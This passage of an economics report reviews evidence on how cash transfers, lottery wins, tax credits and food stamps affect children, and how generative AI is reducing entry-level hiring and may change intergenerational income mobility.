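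Spending on things specifically for children rose by 12.6%. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2025) puts the increase at $32 a month, or about 3% of the extra money, though children also shared in the extra spending on food and housing. Parents supervised their children more closely. Scores on a standard parenting questionnaire improved by 0.05 standard deviations, with much larger gains among families below the poverty line.

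School records from the two states showed no consistent effect on attendance, repeated grades or discipline, and test scores were largely unchanged. In Illinois, children in the high-payment group had worse grades, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Only about 600 children were old enough for college by the end, too few to show whether the payments increased enrollment.

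Parents who received $1,000 also reported more stress and behaviour problems in their children, especially girls. Krause and colleagues suggest that these parents noticed more problems because they were watching more closely. That is plausible, and mothers in the high-payment group of Baby's First Years also more often reported worrying levels of anxiety and depression in their children. However, school records, which don't depend on what parents notice, show no improvement either.

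In the first year, the parents were 20% less likely than the comparison group to report high stress, but the effect had faded by the second year. Their stress rose in the last year, particularly in the final months. OpenResearch thinks this was partly because they knew the payments would stop, which put them in a similar position to workers who know their plant will close.

Few families that received cash payments could build up savings. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) estimates that recipients spent 38 to 50 cents of each extra dollar on everyday goods and services and another 18 to 24 cents on longer-lasting goods. They used almost none of it to pay down debt. The researchers doubt that the money permanently improved the families' finances.

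The trial coincided with full and partial school closures, so its school results may not hold in normal times. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register their trials, now lists it as completed. Bartik, Broockman and colleagues set out in *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"* how they will analyse the period after the payments ended, using data up to March 2026. The analysis should show whether the closer supervision lasted and whether it affected how children did at school.

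Shorter American trials fit the same pattern. Krause and colleagues describe one in Chelsea, Massachusetts, which paid $400 a month for nine months. Fewer parents reported that their children went hungry, but school attendance did not change. In Los Angeles, $1,000 a month for 15 months led more parents to enrol their children in after-school sports or lessons.

Cash has done more for children in poorer countries. *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis* (Knight, 2026) reprints the summary of a review of 115 studies of 72 unconditional cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On average, the payments raised school enrolment and made children taller for their age. Where many children are out of school or short of food, a little money can help with both problems. Almost all American 8-year-olds are already in school, so any educational gain has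 to come from how much they learn there.

### Lottery winners

Lotteries pay much larger sums, and chance decides who wins among players who bought the same number of tickets. *Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini et al., 2016) uses this to study Swedish players and their children. The winners' children used more health care in the following years and may have been less likely to become obese. The effects on their school results and skills were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out large ones.

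*Parental Resources and College Attendance* (Bulman, Fairlie and colleagues, 2021) linked winners of American state lotteries to tax and student-aid records. Children whose parents won more were more likely to go to college, but the effect per dollar was modest, and the total effect was large only for prizes far above the cost of a degree. Whether the win came early or late in the child's teens made no difference. The researchers conclude that a shortage of money alone does not keep young people out of college. This agrees with Hilger's finding that American families spend only about 5 cents of each extra dollar of income on college.

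The effect on college attendance was smaller in poorer families, though one would expect it to be larger if they were the ones who could not afford college. A likely reason, according to Nybom and colleagues, is that children from low-income families may not be prepared for college by the time they could apply. Money that arrives when a child is 16 cannot easily make up for weak schooling in earlier years.

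Lottery prizes are weak evidence about the effects of a lost wage, because most Swedish players were not poor, Sweden already supports people who are, and a single windfall doesn't change what a parent does every day. The results are better evidence of how extra wealth affects ordinary families than of how income affects struggling ones.

### Tax credits and food stamps

The evidence that money helps comes mainly from government programmes. The Earned Income Tax Credit gives low-paid working parents in the United States a yearly refund, often worth thousands of dollars. Dahl and Lochner used its expansion in the 1990s to estimate that an extra $1,000 of family income raised children's test scores by about 6% of a standard deviation, though correcting a coding error later lowered the estimate. At the original rate, the payments in Baby's First Years should have raised scores by more than 20%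 of a standard deviation. Noble and colleagues designed that trial to detect a gain of about that size, but did not find one.

In *The Long-Term Impact of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, Bastian and Michelmore (2018) found that an extra $1,000 of credit while a child was aged 13 to 18 raised the chance of finishing college by about 4% and earnings as a young adult by about 2%. But the credit goes only to parents who work, and the gains came mainly because it led parents to earn more. Nybom and colleagues warn that much of the evidence for an effect of family income comes from a few American programmes with similar conditions.

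Food stamps, which poor families can spend only on food, reached American counties one at a time between 1961 and 1975, so children born in the same year gained access at different ages depending on where they lived. In *Is the Social Safety Net a Long-Term Investment?*, Bailey, Hoynes and colleagues (2024) used these differences to study 17.5 million Americans. Children whose families received food stamps before the child turned 5 later scored 6% of a standard deviation higher on an index of education and skills, and 3% of a standard deviation higher on an index of economic self-sufficiency. They were also less likely to go to prison and lived longer. Hunger was more common in the 1960s than it is now, so the same help might achieve less today.

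American parents can claim tax benefits for a whole year if their child is born by 31 December, so a baby born just before midnight brings a refund about a year earlier than one born just after. Barr, Eggleston and Smith (2022), in *Investing in Infants*, found that for low-income families with a first child the difference was about $1,300, or 10% of a year's income. As young adults, the children whose families had received the money earned at least 1–2% more than the others. They had also done better on school tests, and more of them had finished high school.

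Other payments around birth had no measurable effect. Krause and colleagues cite research on a Spanish bonus of €2,500 per baby, which did not improve children's health or schooling. They also cite Hawkins and colleagues (2024), who studied low-birth-weight American babies whose poor families qualified for large regular payments. These children were no healthier or better educated than similar children whose families did not qualify, and they did no better economically as adults. That result makes it hard to argue that cash works as long as it is generous and starts early.

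### Money that came to a whole community

In the late 1990s, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina began sharing the profits of a new casino among all its members, regardless of income or employment. Each adult received about $4,000 a year. Researchers were already following children in the area, including some from non-member families, who received nothing. Akee and his co-authors measured the difference between children who were younger when the payments began and those who were older, then subtracted the same difference among the non-member children.

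*Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010) estimated that an extra $4,000 a year gave children in the poorest households one more year of schooling by age 21 and reduced their chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22%. A later study of the same families found better emotional health and behaviour in adolescence. The parents seem to have supervised their children more closely, as in the OpenResearch trial, but unlike the trial's payments, these had no end date.

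These are the largest gains in any of the American cash studies, but the sample included only about 350 American Indian children, and there are reasons to think money was not the only cause. The tribe saved each child's share and released it at 18 to those who had finished high school and at 21 to the others, so teenagers had a direct reason to stay in school. A casino also brings jobs to the adults around a child, which can help children whose own parents' income hasn't changed, as Chetty and colleagues found across American counties.

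After companies struck oil in the North Sea in 1969, incomes rose faster around Stavanger, on Norway's south-west coast, than elsewhere in the country. Løken, Mogstad and Wiswall (2012), in *What Linear Estimators Miss*, used the boom as an instrument to estimate how family income affects children's schooling. Extra income seemed to do little or nothing when they estimated one effect for all families, but when they let the effect vary with income, it was large for children of poor parents and small for children of richer parents.

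The two estimates are compatible because a single figure is a weighted average of the effects on different families, with more weight on those whose incomes the boom changed most. Suppose an extra 10,000 kroner adds 0.1 years of schooling in poor families and nothing in others. If poor families carry a tenth of the weight, the average effect is 0.01 years, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

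This could explain why the Swedish lotteries and the layoffs Hilger studied had small average effects, but it can't explain the results of Baby's First Years, in which every family was poor.

### How much the payments should have done

The standard theory at the start of this report predicts that either trial would raise the children's adult incomes very little. The table shows the expected gains if family income over a 20-year childhood matters and about half of the 0.4 elasticity between parents' and children's incomes is causal. The calculation assumes that the 14% average rise in net income over the first three years of Baby's First Years lasted as long as the payments, and that the OpenResearch money raised household income by about 40%.

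| Payment | Rise in family income | As a share of childhood income | Predicted gain in adult income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby's First Years | 14% for 76 months | 4.4% | 0.9% | No clear difference at age 4 |
| OpenResearch | 40% for 36 months | 6.0% | 1.2% | No clear difference at school |
| Tax refund for a first baby | 10% for 12 months | 0.5% | 0.1% | Adult earnings 1–2% higher |

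Adult incomes vary so much that a trial with 1,000 families could not detect a 1% gain. The trials are therefore consistent with the theory, but not with the larger effects that researchers had expected based on the studies of tax credits.

The tax refund had at least ten times the effect that the theory predicts. Barr, Eggleston and Smith found that the parents' incomes stayed higher for years afterwards, so the refund may have kept new parents from falling behind on bills or losing a job at a bad moment. Similarly, in Brazil, a few months of benefits offset far more of the harm to schooling than their size implied. In both cases, the money came when the family's finances were under sudden strain.

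Baby's First Years also paid from birth, but its mothers already had between one and two older children on average, and the money came in small monthly amounts. A family can use a $1,300 refund to pay a deposit or repair a car all at once. That this explains the difference is a guess, but a trial could test it by paying some new parents monthly and others in a lump sum.

The children's ages matter too. Most of the gains from tax credits and food stamps appeared in school-age children or adults, so a test at age 4 may be too early to show them. This explanation fits the OpenResearch results less well, because the trial included children of every age. But its older children had the extra money for only three years, after a childhood without it.

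### What a cheque does not repair

In Canada, the children of laid-off fathers lost more than their fathers' lower income could explain. Some of the extra loss may come from the stress of being out of work and the father's loss of standing at home and in the town. Stress at home also seems to explain part of the harm to Norwegian teenagers.

Cash payments have done little to reduce stress. In Baby's First Years they did not change mothers' stress, mental health or family relationships, and in the OpenResearch trial they relieved stress for about a year. If a parent's distress after a layoff harms children, payments like these would not prevent most of that harm. The trials don't show whether less stress would help, because neither reduced it for long.

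Losing money may also hurt more than gaining the same amount helps. A family that suddenly loses $1,000 a month still owes the same rent, so it has to cut food, fees or savings. A family that gains $1,000 a month can spread it over many small things. The Danish results suggest this, since infants were harmed most in families with few savings and a large fall in income.

Parents' work may help children in ways that a payment can't replace. Single parents in the OpenResearch trial worked 2.6 fewer hours a week than those in the comparison group, while parents who qualified for the tax credit worked more, and only the children of the tax credit parents clearly gained. But working less didn't always harm children. Brazilian parents who qualified for unemployment benefits went back to formal work later, and their teenagers were still more likely to stay in school.

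## Generative AI and young workers since 2022

Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, came into wide use after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Children whose parents have since lost work to it are still growing up or just starting work, so economists cannot yet measure their adult earnings. But they can measure whether young people are finding first jobs in occupations where AI can do much of the work. A bad start to a career can lower earnings for years.

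Most of this research relies on exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. They used the language model GPT-4 to rate the tasks that make up each American occupation. A task counts fully if such a model could at least halve the time it takes, and half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which four count fully and two count half, scores 0.5. The score doesn't separate jobs that AI would take over from jobs it would only make easier.

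### Fewer first jobs in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release.

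They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by 6% overall and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore at 89% of its 2022 level, 19% below the 110% it would have reached if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations. This shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025, so it has kept growing. Workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations gained about 10%.

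Firms did this by hiring fewer young people. Workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and among young workers the drop has been at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay has hardly diverged between these occupations, though the records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use AI, drawing on Anthropic's estimates of how often users hand a task over to its chatbot Claude and how often they work on it together. Young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in how much an occupation's users leaned towards handing tasks over. It did not fall in occupations where users mostly worked with Claude, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in those occupations.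 A general slump in office work would not obviously produce this pattern.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates make firms hire less. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between occupations. It covers firms with records back to 2018, and the 95% ranges are calculated from the published margins of error.

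| Allowing for | Gap by June 2026, percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Share of remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19.5 to +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to +3.2 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that interest rates explained almost none of the drop in junior hiring and remote work explained little of it. But their measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much more of the drop. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted fewer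 junior hires.

Adjusting for education halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. This may be because graduates' jobs would have been in trouble even without AI, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their schooling. Or AI may be best at what people learn from books and lectures, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The researchers therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, and there it extends to workers up to age 30, so it isn't only a problem for graduates.

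Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, which could look like an effect of AI. Leaving out those firms, or all computing occupations, barely changes the result. But the pandemic boom extended to AI-exposed occupations in general. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022. If over-hiring explained the whole fall, it should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

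This argument is fairly strong but not conclusive, because these jobs were already declining before ChatGPT existed, and whatever caused that decline may have continued. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* adds two more possible explanations, which are that exposed occupations may differ from others in how much tariffs affect them and how much they rely on immigrant workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the drop.

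### What the government's figures show

The ADP sample contains many large firms and few small ones. If young people join start-ups instead of big companies, the sample will show fewer young workers even though they still have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was −13.2 points at ADP's firms and −2.2 points in the survey. The survey estimate has a 95% range from −5.5 to +1.1.

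The payroll records and the survey agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers' employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in others. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which probably explains some of the difference. Even so, the national effect up to 2024 may well have been much smaller than the payroll records suggest.

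Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used two official sources with more recent data. Their comparison subtracts older workers' experience from that of young ones:

relative change = (young in exposed jobs − young in other jobs) − (older in exposed jobs − older in other jobs)

This comparison uses employers' records from 21 states up to the end of 2025 and measures percentage changes in employment in logarithms. Employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by about 13% in exposed industries and rose by about 9% in others. Among those aged 35 to 44, it rose slightly in exposed industries. The relative fall was about 16%, close to the ADP figure.

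The same calculation gives a relative fall of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and about 18% for 2008–09, so young workers in these industries had lost ground before generative AI. But in those recessions, exposed industries cut older workers as well, whereas since 2022 older workers there have kept their jobs and the economy has continued to grow. An ordinary slump is therefore a poor explanation for the recent fall, though Meng and Chen did not test whether the three episodes really differ.

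The second official source, a monthly household survey, shows a relative fall of about 12% up to September 2026, which arose because employment elsewhere grew while the number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed. If the survey's small groups are added up differently, the fall shrinks to 2% and is indistinguishable from zero. Meng and Chen also show that the split between fewer hires and more departures depends on how people who start and leave within the same three months are counted, so the claim that fewer hires explain the whole fall rests mainly on the ADP records.

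Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a Census Bureau study by Tucker, which found that hiring of young workers fell in industries exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release. After adjustment, some of that decline seems to have begun before the release. The immediate drop is also a reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused it, since few firms can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

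None of these sources measures unemployment among recent graduates. An unemployment rate would also miss part of the problem, because someone who wanted a job in marketing and took one in a shop counts as employed.

### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do, not what firms have done with it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers directly, working with Denmark's statistical office to survey 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The survey covered eleven highly exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, journalism and teaching. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

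Employment of early-career workers also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark. Their share of jobs, about 8%, dropped by roughly 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. But it dropped no faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not. Given the margin of error, any extra fall where chatbots were encouraged was at most a third of a point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged them, so encouragement could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the decline. Chatbot use also had no effect on pay or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%.

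This is the best evidence that something other than AI is behind the fall, but the study can't compare workplaces that use chatbots with workplaces that don't. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them at work. A firm might also stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI because it expects AI to do their work soon, and Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible explanation. In that case, AI would be responsible for the lost jobs even though its adoption was not.

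The Danish records stop two years after ChatGPT appeared, when most people used chatbots to draft text and look things up, so they don't cover the AI systems of 2026, which can carry out long tasks alone. The American gap has widened since then. It is widest in the states where people use Claude most, and young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 19% there. Those states probably also have more technology firms, so this is only weak evidence that AI is the cause.

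In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI slowed their junior hiring. They inferred adoption from job advertisements, which may not capture ordinary chatbot use. Another study that Meng and Chen cite linked GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. The firm-level evidence is therefore mixed, and settling the question would take records like Denmark's for 2025 and 2026.

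### Call centres

Answering customers' questions is among the work most open to automation, and in poorer countries call centres have given many people their first formal office job. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce-tracking company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

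The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment rose and fell with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then it has stalled or fallen, while other office work has kept growing. This comparison is more informative than the worldwide total because it accounts for how each country's economy was doing.

Call centre workers who change jobs seldom get a better one. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8% of those who moved reached technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where typical pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These figures cover everyone who moved, many of whom may have left by choice. For young people who haven't started work yet, the greater loss is that there are fewer call centre jobs.

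Call centres are still growing in the Philippines, one of the industry's main locations. They and related businesses added about 60,000 workers there in 2025, a 3.7% increase to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). American companies also keep hiring abroad, according to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because work that moves from rich countries to cheaper ones could raise employment in Manila while lowering the world total.

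The Philippine outsourcing industry expects much less growth than it used to. Nearshore Americas reports that its trade association had hoped the industry would employ 2.5 million people by 2028, but now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The industry employed 1.9 million in 2025, so employment might even shrink. The outlook is uncertain partly because of AI and partly because American politicians are considering laws to bring call-centre work home.

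According to an International Labour Organization paper that Revelio Labs cites, few jobs in lower-income countries are highly exposed to automation, but those few are often the entry-level office jobs that have brought women and young people into steady, decent work. Losing 5% of these jobs wouldn't show up in a national poverty rate, but it could remove one of the few ways for a poor family's daughter to get a formal contract.

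### Which families' children are affected?

Robots in Sweden did the most damage to low-paid manual workers and their children. With generative AI, workers with more education and better pay are much more exposed, as US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) notes in the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. Consistent with this, children in Sweden whose parents worked in AI-exposed occupations tended to do better than others.

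Children of well-off parents are more likely to get degrees and enter these occupations, so the drop in entry-level hiring should, on average, affect them more than children of poor parents. Young people in less exposed work, which requires less schooling, have had more jobs to choose from. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which tracks the ADP data each month, shows employment of home health aides growing faster among 22- to 25-year-olds than in any other age group.

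This is an inference from workers' occupations, because the payroll records contain nothing about their parents. Direct evidence on the parents' incomes, or on first-generation graduates (those whose parents have no degree), would be more useful than another measure of how exposed occupations are to AI. Danish researchers have already used registers to link children to their parents' employers, and the same registers could show the family backgrounds of the young people who stopped being hired.

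Suppose children of better-off parents could expect to earn $60,000 a year as adults and children of poor parents $30,000, and AI lowers the first figure to $50,000 without changing the second. If the better-off parents earn four times as much as the poor ones, the intergenerational elasticity falls from 0.50 to 0.37. Relative mobility has risen, even though the poor parents' children earn no more than before and the better-off parents' children earn less.

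The example assumes that no poor child was heading for an exposed job. A more realistic version has 80% of better-off children and 20% of poor children getting exposed jobs. Exposed jobs pay 70 and other jobs pay 20, so average pay is again 60 for better-off children and 30 for poor children. If AI lowers pay in exposed jobs to 57.5, the better-off average falls to 50 and the poor average to 27.5. The elasticity still falls, to 0.43, so mobility appears to improve even though poor children lose 8% of their income on average.

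The result reverses if poor children are the first to miss out on exposed jobs. If their chance of getting one halves to 10% and nothing else changes, their average falls to 25 and the elasticity rises to 0.63. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whom employers still take on when they hire fewer beginners. In earlier closures and recessions, young people from poorer families tended to lose more.

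Exposed work also includes jobs that need no degree, such as bank teller, receptionist, bookkeeping clerk and customer service agent. Women do more of this work than men, and women's employment in the ADP sample has fallen more steeply. In the 1930s, young American women who could no longer become telephone operators often found office work, which is now the kind of work most exposed. In occupations with few graduates, the gap also extends to older workers, which suggests that experience protects workers less in those occupations. The loss of jobs that need no degree may matter more to children of poor parents than job losses among junior consultants.

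### Learning from experts

First jobs also teach people things they cannot learn in class. In the mathematical model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026), AI raises output immediately but slows the growth of skill from one generation to the next.

People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and their skill is tacit, so they can't write it down and novices can learn it only by working beside them. A novice who works for an expert becomes as skilled as that expert. Production takes one expert and some routine work, which either novices or machines can do. Because each expert needs several novices, only the better experts find it worthwhile to produce. Skill grows from one generation to the next because the other experts leave no successors.

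A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Assume that each expert takes on n novices, that the generations are equally large and that every novice finds a place. Then only one expert in n teaches, and the least skilled member of the next generation is as good as the weakest of those teachers. If skills follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, everyone's skill grows by the same factor:

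growth in skill per generation = n^(1/α)

The parameter α is larger when outstanding experts are rarer. If α is 4 and each expert has four novices, the best quarter of experts teach, and skill grows by 41% a generation. If machines take over some of the beginners' work, so that each expert needs only three novices, the best third of experts teach and growth falls to 32%.

In this example, all novices still have jobs. Those the top experts no longer need move to less skilled experts, who can now afford to produce, and total output rises immediately. But these novices learn less and, a generation later, teach less. Youth employment figures would not show this harm.

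In principle, novices could pay the best experts to keep them on, since what they learn is worth a great deal later. But they have no savings, and banks will not lend against knowledge they can neither check nor seize. Wages cannot fall below zero, so novices can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. Automation can therefore leave current and future generations worse off in total, even though firms adopt it willingly.

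The model can also produce the opposite result. If AI saves experts so much supervision time that they can run several projects at once, the best of them may train more novices, and skill grows faster. New tasks that need people have the same effect. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but admits that almost nobody has tracked where displaced juniors go. He cites press reports that some graduates are joining smaller, mid-ranking firms that used to struggle to attract them. Canadians who graduated in recessions also ended up at worse employers, which explained much of their lasting loss of earnings.

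In American payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found weaker employment growth for young workers in jobs that rely on formal, written knowledge, and stronger growth for experienced workers in jobs that rely on practice. The pattern for young workers disappears once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may only reflect that jobs held by graduates have done badly.

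All novices in Ide's model are equally poor, so it does not distinguish rich families from poor ones. In reality, some parents can pay a child's rent during a badly paid placement at a leading firm, or ask their own employer to find the child a placement. As good placements get scarcer, this help should matter more, and children who have it would get a larger share of them. Ide does not show this, but it is the most likely way for his mechanism to affect poverty. Subsidised or paid apprenticeships would work against it. In The Straits Times, the economist JC Punongbayan recommends paid apprenticeships for Philippine call centres, where AI could take over the simple enquiries that recruits learn from.

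### Can AI narrow the gap?

In experiments, AI usually helps weaker workers most. Noy and Zhang gave college-educated professionals short writing tasks, first without AI and then with it. Barr reports that AI cut the time they took by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%, with the largest gains among those who had done worst without it. In a customer support centre, AI assistance raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by much more for inexperienced agents.

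Both studies compared people who already had similar jobs or schooling. Lombardi (2026), in *AI can equalize not eliminate fundamental abilities*, instead describes an experiment she and her co-authors ran with people of different education levels. Participants had to answer an email from an imaginary boss by analysing several sources of information, and a random half could use an AI assistant. Without it, people with only a high-school diploma did significantly worse than those with further education. The assistant improved both groups' performance and shrank the gap between them by 75%.

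Using the assistant did not seem to weaken participants' understanding. When they answered questions about their reasoning immediately afterwards, without the assistant, those who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated kept some of their gain. However, one short task can't show how relying on AI for years affects people. A quarter of the gap also remained, partly because more-educated participants gave the assistant clearer and more specific instructions.

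If AI lets people without degrees do graduates' work, employers might open those jobs to them, which would help poor children directly. The Danish data provide slight evidence of this. Chatbot users moved into new occupations more often than non-users, especially into IT support and office work, which require no formal qualification. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other Danish workers' earnings. But people often change occupation for better pay, so not all of that difference can be attributed to chatbots, and too few users moved to raise users' average pay.

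Participants in an experiment are given both a job and the AI tool, so the results don't show whether AI makes it easier or harder for an unemployed 22-year-old to find work. A firm whose beginners solve 15% more problems may win more business and hire more beginners, or it may need fewer people to solve the same number of problems. In the payroll data, young customer service workers are among those whose employment has fallen, even though the call-centre experiment found that AI helped beginners most. Lombardi similarly argues that AI could close the performance gap while the entry-level jobs that less-educated workers depend on disappear.

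AI use is also unequal. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high-school education or less. Much of that gap must come from their jobs, since a roofer has less use for a chatbot than a lawyer. But employers also make a difference. In Denmark, 28% of workers used chatbots daily where the employer encouraged it and provided both tools and training, compared with about 7% where the employer did none of these. A young person who starts at a firm that offers this support will probably learn to use AI well, while one who starts elsewhere will have to work it out alone.

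### Surnames

AI could also affect young people's chances by helping employers choose between them. *Algorithmic Inheritance* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025) tested whether a language model judges people by their surname. It used 600 surnames from the United States and Thailand, including names from lists of billionaires, names of old dynasties, common names and altered spellings of elite names. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, gave 72,000 ratings from 0 to 10, scoring each name for qualities such as wealth and intelligence and for how strongly it would recommend the person for a job, a school or a loan.

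The model rated Americans with elite names about 2 points wealthier and about half a point more intelligent than those with common names. In both the United States and Thailand, higher intelligence ratings went with stronger recommendations for executive posts, leadership roles and loans. The names' direct effects were small. In Thailand, a dynastic name raised the recommendation for an executive post by 0.14 points. For American billionaires' names, the study reports a gain of 0.12 points, which falls outside its own 95% range of 0.20 to 0.68, so the size of that bias is unclear.

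For entry-level jobs, the bias was reversed. The model marked Americans with elite names down by about half a point, apparently because it predicted they were unlikely to want those jobs. Adding qualifications to the name removed most of the bias, though some remained for candidates with weak qualifications.

This is weak evidence that AI will help pass privilege on. Real applications include qualifications, and very few middle-class applicants have a billionaire's surname. The study doesn't show how the model would treat a poor child's name compared with an ordinary one, which is what matters for poverty. Many other models have since overtaken the one it tested. A more useful test would give current models complete applications that differ only in signs of a poor background, such as the school or postcode.

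### Chip imports and mobility in China

Only one study so far links AI itself to the connection between parents' and children's incomes. *Artificial Intelligence and Intergenerational Income Mobility in China*, a conference paper, combines a national household survey from 2010 to 2022 with each province's imports of high-performance graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. In simplified form, it estimates:

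child's income = constant + (b + 0.01 × log of chip imports) × parents' income

The extra 0.01 means parents' income matters slightly more in provinces that import more chips. It applies to each 2.7-fold rise in imports (one unit of the logarithm), so a tenfold rise would add about 0.023 to the coefficient, which is small next to the American rank–rank slope of 0.34. The link appears only among people born after 1980, whose schooling and early careers overlapped with the spread of digital technology. The researchers conclude that AI entrenches privilege.

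The survey ends in the year ChatGPT was released, so the study does not measure the effect of generative AI on young workers. Graphics processors are also used for video games, research and cryptocurrency mining, and a chip imported into one province may end up in another. Provinces that import many graphics processors are also likely to have more technology companies, more expensive housing and stronger competition for good schools, any of which could make parents' money matter more.

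The contrast between birth years could have another cause. People born after 1980 also grew up during China's market reforms, when income gaps widened, and that alone could make their parents' incomes matter more to them. A stricter test would compare each province with itself over time, as the study of Chinese robots did, and use data from after 2022.

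## If income shifts from wages to capital

Young people whom firms have stopped hiring still need a job to live on. If machines did most of the work, more of a country's income would go to the people who own the machines, and children's prospects would depend more on what their parents could leave them. Economists call the part of national income that goes to workers the labour share and the part that goes to owners the capital share. In rich countries the capital share has usually been between 20% and 40%, though it recently reached 44% in American business outside farming, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel.

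A person's income is the sum of wages and income from capital, such as dividends, rent and profits. The overall elasticity between parents' and children's incomes is therefore an average of two elasticities:

overall elasticity = wage share × wage elasticity + capital share × capital elasticity

Suppose the elasticity is 0.4 for wages and 0.7 for capital income, and someone gets $70 from wages and $30 from capital. If their parents' income had been 1% higher, their wages would be 28 cents higher and their capital income 21 cents higher. That is 49 cents on $100, so the elasticity of their total income is 0.49. If they got $40 from wages and $60 from capital, the gains would be 16 and 42 cents, and the elasticity would be 0.58. Children whose parents have four times the income of other parents would have about twice the income of other children at an elasticity of 0.49, and 2.2 times at 0.58.

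The formula is exact for one person but only approximate for a country, because most people own very little capital. According to Barr, the bottom half of American households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth and the top tenth hold 59%. For a child with no capital, the elasticity stays at 0.4 and the harm comes through lower wages. If the labour share fell from 70% to 40% while national income stayed the same, people who live on wages would lose 43% of their income. If national income also doubled, they would gain 14% but still fall far behind owners of capital.

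### How closely children's wealth follows their parents'

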